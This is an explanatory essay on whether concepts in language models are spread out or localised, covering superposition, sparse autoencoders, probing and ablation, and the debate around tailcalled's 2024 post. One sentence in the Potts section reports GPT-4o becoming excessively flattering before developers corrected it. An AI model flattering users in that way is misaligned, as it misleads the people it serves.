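# Are concepts in language models spread out or found in specific components?

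## What it means for a concept to be in one place

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts how it continues. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often billions of them, until the predictions are good, and nobody decides what any single number is for. Yet a trained model behaves as though it had picked up concepts. After "Mary lost her phone, so" it gives "she" a high probability and "he" a low one. The field of interpretability studies how networks do this, and a recurring question is where in the network a concept like gender is located. If it is in one small part, people can hope to inspect that part, switch it off or correct it. There seems to be little hope of this if the concept is spread throughout the network, and in 2024 a forum writer called tailcalled argued that there is little hope for roughly that reason. But "in one place" has several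 meanings, and a concept can be in one place in one sense and spread across the network in another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form that suits the question. The text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the sequence, the model keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and then passes through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each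 possible next token.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions by reading from the stream at one token and writing to it at another. For example, it can carry information about "Mary" to the position where the model has to predict a pronoun. The heads in a layer work independently and in parallel. The MLP block works at one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of the result to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries.

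The multipliers in all these sums are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes for one input, such as a neuron's output on the word "Mary". While the model processes a sentence about Mary, an activation carries her gender. When it processes a sentence about gravel, there may be no such activation, but the weights that could produce it are still there.

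Neurons, heads, MLP blocks and layers are components, meaning parts that the architecture supplies. The individual entries of the residual stream are less clearly components. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if you rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. So the question "which entry of the stream holds gender?" has no stable answer. A direction, meaning a weighted combination of entries (or of neurons) treated as a single axis, does survive the rotation.

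### Local and distributed codes

The terms "local" and "distributed" come from connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tried to explain human mental abilities with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the definitions that people still use. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, described the traditional proposals about the brain as the two extremes of one concept per neuron and a fully distributed "holographic" store.

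One advantage of spreading a concept over many units is generalisation. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If each animal has its own unit, this changes only the chimpanzee unit's connections and has no effect on gorillas. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns over the same units, the new fact partly carries over to gorillas without any extra mechanism. Another advantage is that fewer units are needed for a given accuracy. Hinton and colleagues considered units that each respond to a wide zone in a space of possibilities. The zones overlap, so the combination of active units identifies a point. For n units with zones of radius r in k dimensions, accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times more accurate, even though each unit responds less specifically. The method breaks down when many things are present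 at once, because each zone then contains several of them.

The 1986 chapter also discusses how a network stores patterns in its weights. An inactive pattern exists nowhere in the network, but the network can re-create it because learning changed the weights. Each weight helps store many patterns, so no single memory has its own location. Hinton and his co-authors still expected networks to have separate modules for very different jobs, with distributed codes inside each module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

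Writers have used "distributed" to mean different things. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder surveyed these uses in 1991, and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarizes his findings. Some writers meant only that a representation is extended, with many units for each item. Others meant the overlapping zones just described. Van Gelder preferred a stronger definition, in which different items use the same resources, and he held that this sharing comes in degrees. His thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had already treated such sharing as the essence of distribution and called it superposition. Interpretability researchers now use that word for a narrower case, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

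In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton noted that every neuron must represent something, so every code is local when described in its own terms. "Distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between two sets of things, such as concepts and neurons. He compared calling a code distributed to saying that an object is moving, which only makes sense relative to something else.

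### Two neurons, two concepts

A small worked example makes the point concrete. Let g be the gender of a word, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine), and let n be its number, from −1 (singular) to 1 (plural). Values in between stand for words that only lean one way. A toy network has two neurons with activations

a₁ = 0.6g + 0.8n

a₂ = 0.8g − 0.6n

| Word | g | n | a₁ | a₂ | 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
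| queen | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 1 |
| queens | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| king | −1 | −1 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1 |
| kings | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −1 |
| nurses (leans feminine) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

Neuron 1 does not reliably indicate gender, because it is lower for "queen" than for "kings". Neuron 2 does better, with the right sign for all four royal words, but it takes the same value, −0.2, for "king" and "nurses". So neither neuron determines gender by itself. The last column recovers g exactly for every word because the terms in n cancel: 0.36g + 0.48n + 0.64g − 0.48n = g. Similarly, 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂ recovers n. Gender is therefore spread over the two neurons, but it can be read exactly along one direction in the space of their activations.

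Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this kind of distribution trivial because it is only a rotated local code (here also mirror-flipped). The two directions are perpendicular, so gender and number never interfere. The harder cases begin with a third concept, because two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions. Still, the rotation is enough to stop a researcher from finding either concept by examining neurons one by one.

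The choice of units can also affect how easily people interpret them. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 560 participants pictures that strongly activated either a single neuron or a learned direction in an image classifier, then asked which of two new pictures belonged with them. Participants did better with the directions, and the advantage was largest in the deepest layers. This is a preprint about vision, so it is only weak evidence about language models.

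### Five ways of being spread out

A concept can be spread over **token positions** as well as neurons. In "Mary lost her phone, so", gender is available at "Mary" from the start, and an attention head may have copied it to "so" by the time the model needs a pronoun. A researcher who erases it at "Mary" after the copy will see no change, and might wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

A concept can be spread over **layers** because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose five layers each add 0.2g along the gender direction. The total is g, which any later layer can read, but no layer supplied more than a fifth of it. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the stream until some layer deletes it, so finding gender at layer 20 is little evidence that layer 20 helped put it there.

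Whether a concept is spread over weights is a separate question from whether it is spread over activations. Hinton and colleagues described how a network can change a very large number of weights very slightly to store a new item without erasing old ones. The changes add up for the new pattern and mostly cancel out for unrelated ones. A concept learned this way could still appear as a single direction in the activations, even though no small group of weights produces it. Tailcalled's doubts are mainly about this spread over weights.

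A concept can also be stored in **redundant copies**, which people often confuse with distribution over neurons. Each redundant copy is complete, whereas each neuron in the toy network holds only part of the information, mixed with something else. If two neurons both carry g, and a later layer uses only the sign of their sum, deleting either one changes nothing and deleting both removes gender altogether. A researcher who deletes one neuron at a time would therefore miss both copies, even though each may be confined to a single neuron.

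Olah describes another way a concept can be spread out, which he calls composition. A network may have one neuron for "green" and another for "square", and represent a green square by activating both. The object is then spread over two neurons, while each property is in one, so whether a concept is in one place can depend on whether it is an object or a property.

### Three tests

Claims that a concept is localised rest on three kinds of evidence. Researchers can *read* the concept from a few units, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict the concept from activations. They can *intervene* by changing the activations of a few units while the model runs and observing its output. The most common intervention is ablation, which removes the units' contribution. Or they can *edit* a few weights permanently and test whether the model's behaviour changes as intended,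 including on rephrased questions, while unrelated behaviour stays the same.

These three approaches can give different answers. If the toy network had a third neuron that equals g but has outgoing weights of zero, a probe could read gender from it perfectly, but ablating it would have no effect. Olah has a subtler case, a network with one neuron for each pair of colour and shape. A probe can detect "red" by adding up the red-circle neuron, the red-square neuron and so on, but the probe is then building the concept itself, and Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that this network has a red feature.

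Conversely, ablating a neuron can stop a model from using a concept that can't be read from that neuron. For example, one neuron might signal only that a pronoun comes next, and later layers might use gender only when that neuron is active. Ablating it would stop the model from choosing between "he" and "she", although the neuron's activation doesn't show which gender applies.

Interventions can also mislead in a less obvious way, by making two concepts seem to be in separate neurons when both neurons carry both concepts. In the toy network, suppose later layers take gender from the sign of 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ and number from the sign of 0.8a₁ − 0.6a₂. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves number correct for all four royal words but makes gender wrong for two of them. Setting neuron 1 to zero instead leaves gender correct for all four but makes number wrong for two. Neurologists call this pattern a double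 dissociation, and many have taken it as a sign that two functions are located in separate parts of the brain.

This is an old dispute. According to LibreTexts, the psychologist Martha Farah showed in 1994 that damage to distributed networks could imitate the selective deficits of patients. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 by training a network on a logic problem and removing its 16 hidden units one at a time. They found that the more local a unit's function, the more severe and specific the damage. The toy network partly supports both sides. Neuron 2 leans towards gender (0.8 against 0.6), and the ablation detects that lean, but it doesn't show that gender is located there and number elsewhere.

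Editing also has limits as a test of where a concept is. Reversing the signs of the two weights that carry gender to the pronoun prediction makes the model swap "he" and "she". The edit succeeds, at least on this one output, but it doesn't show how the model identified Mary as feminine. Conversely, a single direction might pass the reading and intervention tests for gender, while the facts that supply it lie in thousands of separate rows of the embedding table, one for each name. Correcting them all at the source would then take thousands of changes.

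A claim that gender is or isn't localised is therefore hard to check unless it specifies the units, how many of them the test may use and how they are counted, a comparison, and the inputs. "One direction", "one neuron" and "one layer" are not comparable amounts, because one direction may involve thousands of neurons and one layer contains thousands. The comparison is needed because if 50 random neurons do as well as the chosen 50, the test hasn't localised gender to the chosen ones. The result also depends on the inputs. For example, the sign of neuron 2 is enough to identify gender correctly in all four royal words, but not once "nurses" is added.

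## The argument that studying weights and activations is unpromising

Tailcalled's 2024 post opens with a creation story in which a beam of sunlight shatters the world into "shards". The shards keep splitting, first into plants and animals, then into farmers and bandits, and eventually into kings, merchants and money. The story illustrates the view that everything important branched off from something larger and can be understood only through that larger thing. Kings exist because farmers have crops and bandits want to take them, so someone can learn why there are kings by studying farmers and bandits, but not by cataloguing a king's molecules. Any information the molecules hold about his place in society is spread thinly over all of them, and a researcher who misses a few will lose it.

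The post applies this view to neural networks. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. People can understand a thing only through the larger forces it came from.
2. Training lets those forces leave imprints on a network.
3. The imprints have no reason to gather in any one spot, either in the weights or in the activations.
4. So studying weights and activations is "pretty doomed".

The second premise is close to a description of how training works. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight. Each number gives the change in the model's error if that weight rose slightly. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, a procedure called gradient descent. In the simplest version, with one example per step, the weights after T steps are

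w_T = w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

where w₀ is the random starting point, η is the step size and g_t is the gradient at step t. The finished weights are therefore the starting point plus a sum of imprints, and each imprint is as long as the whole list of weights.

Almost the only support the post gives for the third premise is that this formula doesn't single out any part of the network. That support is weak, because the formula doesn't imply an even spread either. If a neuron outputs zero on an example, the weights leading out of it get a gradient of zero, so that example leaves no imprint on them. Where the imprints end up depends on what the network has already learned.

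Tailcalled also concedes that future AI systems may well use architectures that concentrate their representations, both to make the systems easier to interpret and to make them better agents. Tailcalled thinks interpretability might work better on such systems.

### Studying the data instead

If the forces behind the data are what matter, researchers should study how outside factors, such as the dataset, influence the network. Tailcalled recommends this in principle but complains that datasets are a jumble. For current models, Tailcalled prefers the approach of the writer Janus, who studies how different companies' styles of alignment training affect their models' character. The post also suggests building software around interchangeable models and comparing how each behaves inside it.

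Another suggestion is to cluster training examples by their gradients. If g_x and g_y are the gradients of two examples, a small training step of size η on x changes the error on y by about −η(g_x · g_y). When the product g_x · g_y is large and positive, training on one example reduces the error on the other, so the two probably require the same skill.

Tailcalled sees two problems with this. Each example is only a fragment of the larger picture (a sentence about a king's taxes needn't mention bandits), so the clusters won't match the real shards. And a gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights, so the calculation would take an enormous amount of computation. The second problem is manageable for a small set of examples. For a model with 70 million weights, the gradients of 10,000 examples come to 700 billion numbers, but a researcher can process them in blocks and keep only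 the table of similarities, which has 100 million entries whatever the size of the model. Clustering an entire training set would still be impractical, because the table grows with the square of the number of examples.

One reader pointed out that Eric Michaud and colleagues had already clustered examples by gradient as part of their quantization model, a proposed explanation for why language models' error falls so regularly as the models grow. On this model, knowledge and skills come in discrete chunks called quanta, which a network learns starting with the most frequently used. Suppose the share of examples that require the k-th quantum is proportional to k^−(α+1). Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its avoidable error comes from the later ones, whose shares add up to something proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.5, it must learn four times as many quanta to halve that error.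 They confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They then used gradients to sort a language model's predictions into skills and found, tentatively, that the frequencies of the skills roughly follow this power law.

If that holds up, the imprints have more structure than the post suggests. They could still be spread out, because a cluster of similar gradients can involve weights in every layer.

Studying only the data also has a weakness, because many different procedures can fit the same data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers as angles, rather than adding and carrying as people would. It added a and b by combining rotations, using identities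 such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. A list of correct sums is equally consistent with both procedures, and researchers found out which one was used by examining the network.

### Scattered concepts and shadows

One commenter noticed that the post can be read in two ways. It could mean that a language model has concepts like gender, each spread across many weights and activations. Or it could mean that the model never learns the simple, compressed concept and has only many partial traces of the real thing, which tailcalled calls "shadows".

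Tailcalled's answer supports the second reading. A real feature of the world breaks into many fragments. People collect some of them and turn them into knowledge, which breaks into fragments again when they write it down. Both kinds of fragment reach the network through its training data, and each leaves its own trace. With gender, the first kind would include ordinary sentences in which Mary is "she", and the second would include biology textbooks. Together the traces connect the model to the real feature well enough for the model to be useful, but it has no simple representation that corresponds to that simple feature.

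The two readings need different evidence. If a concept is scattered, a better choice of units may bring it together, as a single direction did for gender in the toy network. If the model contains only shadows of the concept, no choice of units will help, because there is no concept to bring together. Each shadow could still be local. For example, a model could have one direction for pronouns and another, unconnected direction for reproductive biology. Finding a single direction for pronouns is therefore evidence against the claim that imprints never concentrate, but not against the claim that there are only shadows.

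It is harder to say what would count against the claim about shadows. Tailcalled later distinguished four things a model might represent about kings: the root cause of there being kings, the whole of a king (including his effect on the kingdom), his physical make-up, and symbols such as the word "king". Tailcalled thinks language models will certainly represent the symbols and may hold some scattered information about the cause and the physical make-up, but "absolutely do not" represent the whole. Asked whether people do, tailcalled replied that many don't, including most of the forum's readers. By that standard, the lack of a representation in neural networks gives little reason to expect less from studying them than from studying people.

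Another participant made the more modest prediction that models encode many salient aspects of their surroundings in specific places in activation space, but not all of the implications. Researchers can check this. When the same person asked what a better kind of model would look like, tailcalled cited company accounts, which trace revenue from products to totals and then out to expenses. Tailcalled conceded that a prompt might make a language model represent things this way, but said that wouldn't explain how the model works in ordinary use.

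### From "spread out" to "not worth studying"

One reader was confused about why nobody should study the imprints if they are spread out, and pointed out that neuroscientists make progress although thoughts don't sit in individual cells. Tailcalled answered that researchers may find plenty of facts about a network's insides, but that the facts won't be relevant to anything important. Tailcalled is also pessimistic about neuroscience by default.

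That reply depends on the view about explanation and adds little to it. The passage about the king's molecules also contains a separate argument, that spread-out information is easy to lose. How easy depends on how the information is encoded, even when it is completely spread out. If a network stored a yes-or-no fact as whether the number of active neurons is odd or even, a researcher who overlooked one neuron would have to guess the fact. But suppose each of 1,000 neurons carries g, the gender value from the toy network, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3. It is hard to estimate g from one neuron, but averaging all 1,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 3/√1000, or about 0.095. Losing 100 of the neurons raises it only to 0.1.

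Molecules can also illustrate the opposite conclusion. The temperature of a gas depends on all of its molecules, and a thermometer measures it without locating any of them. Researchers also have access to every weight and activation in a neural network. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) similarly argues against sceptics in general that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty. Potts slightly overstates the advantage, because people designed the architecture and the training but not the procedures inside a trained model.

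### Whether a better set of units exists

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq asked tailcalled what "one spot" meant. He agreed that imprints needn't gather in particular entries of the network's list of weights, if that was the meaning. In his view, this only shows that researchers must find another way to represent the weights, one that follows the algorithm the network has learned. Such a representation might have little to do with neurons, heads or layers.

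Few specialists would dispute the part he conceded. Sharkey and colleagues, whose many co-authors include Bushnaq, state that networks don't naturally divide into architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. If the post's third premise is about components, much of the field already accepts it and still studies weights and activations.

However, Bushnaq's reply shows only that a better set of units could exist, and a researcher who is free to choose any units can find "structure" almost anywhere. In a residual stream with 512 entries, if nearly any 513 examples are assigned to two groups, even by coin toss, some direction and threshold will separate the groups. A direction for gender is interesting only if it also works on examples that weren't used to choose it. Efforts to split up the weights themselves have to meet the same standard.

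Tailcalled responded by changing the subject to text generation. To write a paragraph with a language model, software picks a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the input and runs the model again. This loop adds a connection from output back to input, and tailcalled complained that interpretability researchers rarely include it in their accounts.

A reader called this a reasonable but separate argument, since researchers would still understand each individual run of the model. That seems right, though the limitation is real, because reasoning that extends over several hundred tokens may not be complete in any single run. But the runs are connected through text, which people can read. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called being able to read models' thoughts "so convenient" but also "very fragile", and warned developers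 against doing anything that would make the thoughts impossible to monitor.

### Features of text and features of reality

Nanda objected to the post based on evidence from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, corresponds to a direction in activation space. Nanda argued that if tailcalled were right, SAEs shouldn't find abstract features, because no single direction at a single token should represent them. Yet Anthropic had reported many abstract features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

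Tailcalled replied that SAEs find features of words and text, which aren't the same as features of reality. This preserves the claim about shadows but conflicts with the post's denial that imprints gather in any one spot in the activations. If SAEs do find directions for properties of text, then at least some imprints gather, and the third premise needs a restriction that the post didn't give.

Another participant answered that these models learn to predict text, so a feature is good for explaining the model if removing it changes the predictions, whether or not the feature matches reality. As an example, they cited a gender feature that affected the probabilities of pronouns in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. But tailcalled considered the training task part of the problem, because predicting each token from the ones before it treats the past as determining the future, whereas in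 the world, larger things determine smaller ones.

SAEs may also fail to recover the units a model uses, which is a separate concern from tailcalled's. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that a model's own features should be a property of its weights, whereas SAEs learn theirs from activations on a dataset. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* also argues that the features a model computes with needn't form a dictionary for its activations.

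The toy network shows how that could happen. Its two activations encode gender g and number n. To predict "she", later layers might use h = (g − n)/2, which they can read along a single direction. It equals 1 for "queen", 0 for "king" and "queens", and −1 for "kings". But g and n are enough to rebuild both activations, so a dictionary trained to rebuild them can do so without an entry for h, even if h determines the pronoun. Some features may not even fit on a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyses how such multi-dimensional features affect what SAEs learn as their dictionaries grow.

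### The anisogamy challenge

Tailcalled proposed testing the gender feature by removing it and seeing whether the network loses its ability to talk about anisogamy. Anisogamy is reproduction by two unlike sex cells, typically a large, immobile egg and a small, mobile sperm. Biologists define female and male by which kind an organism produces.

The person who had brought up the feature didn't expect a model as small as Pythia-70M to have one that covered both pronouns and gametes. But a larger model might, and when asked, GPT-4o gave a fluent account of how the two are related. Tailcalled accepted that GPT-4o has some information about the relationship but said this information was unlikely to be in the weights or the activations. Taken literally, that is hard to believe, because the prompt contained only the question and the answer had to come from what training had put into the weights.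 Tailcalled presumably meant that the weights contain no compact representation of the relationship, which repeats the claim about shadows.

There is a decent case that one feature shouldn't control both pronoun use and knowledge about gametes. English speakers use "she" correctly without having heard of anisogamy, and some use it for ships. The French word for table is grammatically feminine. Biologists call some willow trees female, though nobody needs a gendered pronoun for them. A model that kept pronouns apart from gametes might be representing two different things accurately. This separation is a failure only if one already accepts the post's first premise, that people must understand gender through the larger force it came from.

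However, biology texts constantly pair eggs with "female" and sperm with "male", and ordinary texts pair "female" with "she". A network that had learned a single representation could use it for all of these. To meet the challenge, a direction found on pronouns would have to work, unchanged, on biology. Researchers call this kind of reuse across tasks transfer.

The experiment would need carefully chosen prompts. If removing the gender direction spoiled the model's answer to "The sex that produces eggs is called", the model might only have lost the ability to produce the word "female". "The larger of the two gametes is the" avoids that problem, but a model could complete it from facts about cells, without using gender. To be persuasive, the experiment would have to show that removing the direction harms answers to both kinds of prompt but not to unrelated questions, such as whether a virus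 is larger than a bacterium. If the direction affected only pronouns, it would be a narrower feature than its label suggests, though still a local one.

### Why reuse might concentrate a concept

One commenter in the thread accepted the post's conclusion about weights but rejected it for activations. The commenter argued that the pressures that produce kings matter in some situations, such as when farmers meet bandits, and hardly at all in others, such as when the tide comes in, so a model benefits from telling these situations apart. Once it can do so, many later inferences can use the result, and training should push them all to use the same upstream feature rather than redundant, incomplete copies.

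The arithmetic of gradients gives this some support. Suppose one unit computes h = u·x from an input x, where u is a weight, and feeds it to m different predictions y₁ to y_m through weights v₁ to v_m. If L is the total error, the gradient for u is

∂L/∂u = (v₁ ∂L/∂y₁ + … + v_m ∂L/∂y_m) · x

The shared unit learns from all m predictions at once. If each prediction had its own copy, each copy would learn from only one term of this sum. Sharing therefore speeds up learning, as long as the predictions call for changes in the same direction. Sharkey and colleagues call a broader version of this idea, that generalisation comes from shared computation, a fundamental hypothesis in deep learning.

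The argument applies differently to weights. A single activation can indicate when gender matters, but the weights that produce it may include a separate entry for every name and noun.

A transformer's layout limits the pressure towards sharing. Heads in the same layer can't use each other's results, and an inference made in layer 3 can't use a feature that is only finished in layer 10, so some duplication is to be expected. The reply's author cited SAE work on the residual stream as support, and tailcalled answered with the four things a model might represent about kings. Tailcalled granted that an SAE might contain a direction for talk of farmers and bandits, and denied only that the direction would capture kings themselves.

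### Complex systems

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) reaches a pessimistic conclusion about studying weights and activations. It compares AI models to weather systems, organisms and minds, which are complex systems with huge numbers of parts joined by many weak connections. Scientists study such systems through their large-scale patterns. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual air molecules. People often can't explain their own choices in detail either, such as why they parked in one space rather than the next.

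They also argue that leading models are too large to be explained briefly. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while researchers want an explanation that fits into a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, the model itself could have been far smaller. Short explanations also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This argument works well against explaining an entire model in a paragraph, but it is much weaker against explaining one thing the model does. A table of the products of every pair of whole numbers below a million has a trillion entries, but the rule for multiplication is short. The explanation for gender in the toy network is 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. The point about unusual cases is stronger. Bushnaq speculates that if someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still get many of the most common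 predictions roughly right. If so, an explanation could closely match a model's average behaviour and still leave out most of what the model can do.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to disappointing results in the field. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. A team at DeepMind spent months tracing one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and the parts they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In a test of detecting harmful intent, SAEs lost to a simple baseline. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that SAEs may struggle because concepts are distributed too widely, or because models don't work with a neat set of human concepts at all. These explanations are close to the two readings of tailcalled's post, and the failures don't show which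 is correct.

According to the essay on the AI Frontiers website, DeepMind researchers had deprioritised their work on SAEs. The newsletter edition instead reports that DeepMind had deprioritised all of mechanistic interpretability, the project of working out the procedures inside networks. The website version agrees with the essay's later discussion of SAEs, and it is much weaker evidence against the field.

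Unlike tailcalled, Hendrycks and Hiscott still want to study activations. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and amplifies or suppresses them, for example to make a model more honest. They take the spread of concepts over neurons as a reason to work with larger units, while tailcalled takes it as a reason to look elsewhere. Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that removing entire layers often changes a model's behaviour little. This is a good reason to doubt explanations in terms of single components, although it could equally mean that the model contains redundant copies.

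Three months later, Potts published a defence of interpretability that addresses sceptics in general and doesn't mention Hendrycks and Hiscott. He answers the charge that the field has produced nothing useful by listing improvements that came from looking inside networks. In 2013, for instance, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysis to find a record-setting image classifier. He concedes a good deal on safety. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, they did this without analysing its weights or activations. Potts would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for the long term.

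Some researchers have responded to results like these by judging interpretability methods on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes that approach, using the example of a system that takes in a model's activations and answers questions about them. Such a system may be useful, but it can make up the reasoning it reports, and it doesn't show how the model works. The critique is also relevant to tailcalled's conclusion, because "worth studying" can mean useful for understanding a model or useful for controlling one, and a method may do only one of these well.

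### Knowledge without a feature

Lewis Smith, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gives a more precise account of how a network might contain knowledge that it doesn't store in any one place. He wrote it partly in response to a picture in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of notes that Anthropic asked people to treat like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting.

Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak hypothesis that networks represent many things as directions in activation space. He doubts two stronger assumptions behind much of the work on SAEs: that networks represent everything this way (the strong hypothesis), and that each direction has one meaning, which people can understand without looking at the rest of the network. If both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

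One difficulty is deciding what counts as a simple concept. It is unclear whether "dog" and "greyhound" are two concepts or one is a variation on the other. A related problem arises when a model combines properties. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An SAE with spare capacity might learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, which would describe the network less accurately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) raises similar doubts about whether SAEs can provide a unique and complete list of features.

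Smith's deeper objection uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. A chess program might look up a stored rule about how knights move. Or it might have many separate routines that together produce only legal knight moves, without storing the rule anywhere. Similarly, AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, may choose one move over another because of the results of 200 moves of search. The program must represent its decision at some point, but the reasons for it may exist only in the system as a whole.

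This idea is similar to tailcalled's shadows, but easier to test. A model could handle gender tacitly, through thousands of associations between particular names and particular pronouns. It would then have no gender direction to remove, and a probe that seemed to find one might be adding up the associations itself. The gender feature in Pythia-70M suggests that such associations don't fully explain how models handle pronouns, but they may explain other things that models know.

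Smith questions how much people can expect from looking for features, though he doesn't think it is hopeless. The search may turn up an explicit representation of a particular worrying idea, and one is enough to show that the model represents that idea. But a list of features, however long, can't guarantee that a model is safe, because it can't show that nothing important is tacit.

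## How a network can hold more concepts than neurons

Tailcalled and the post's critics agree that a single neuron in a language model rarely stands for a single concept. One explanation is that a model has to keep track of far more concepts than it has neurons. It could do this by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks learn to do this under certain conditions.

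### Features as directions

Their work starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts. The first is that a network's activations break down into features that people can understand independently of each other. The second is that each feature has a direction. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction Wᵢ, the activation vector is the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A feature's value can depend on the text in a complicated way, and only the step from values to activations has to be this simple. Some of the evidence for directions comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen". We would also expect directions because a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can read a feature from its direction in one step, while other ways of storing the feature might take several layers to decode.

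If all the directions had to be perpendicular, a layer could hold only as many features as it has neurons. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The drawback is interference, which means that anything that reads one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

### The toy model

The toy model tries to squeeze n feature values into a smaller number of hidden values, m, and then recover them. It computes

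h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the hidden vector, and x′ is the attempted copy of x. Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by the transpose Wᵀ gives a reading of each feature along that same direction, b adds a constant (the bias) to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Elhage and colleagues invented the data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each also has an importance Iᵢ, which determines how much its errors count in the loss:

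L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

They varied sparsity and importance, trained a network for each setting and looked at W. Without the ReLU, the network gave perpendicular directions to the m most important features and ignored the others, however sparse the features were. Representing another feature would have lowered one part of the loss, but the interference would have raised another part by at least as much. With the ReLU, the network did the same when features were active all the time. As features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

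The ReLU matters because it removes negative interference. For example, a single hidden value, h = x₁ − x₂, can encode two features. If only the first is active, ReLU(h) returns x₁ and ReLU(−h) returns zero. If only the second is active, ReLU(h) returns zero and ReLU(−h) returns x₂. The code fails when both are active because they partly or wholly cancel. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that as the two features become rarer, the ReLU reading explains nearly all of their variation, while the best linear reading explains only half.

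When networks were trained to represent five features with two hidden values, the number they kept depended on how sparse the features were. With dense features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

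### The pentagon

Features A, B, C, D and E are arranged in order around the pentagon, and each direction has length 1. Neighbours are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. Features that aren't neighbours are 144° apart and overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. When only A is active, with value 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero but leaves the 0.31s. A bias of −0.31 brings those to zero too, but also lowers A's reading to 0.69.

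| Active features (value 1) | | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | raw reading | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| | after bias and ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | raw reading | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| | after bias and ReLU | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
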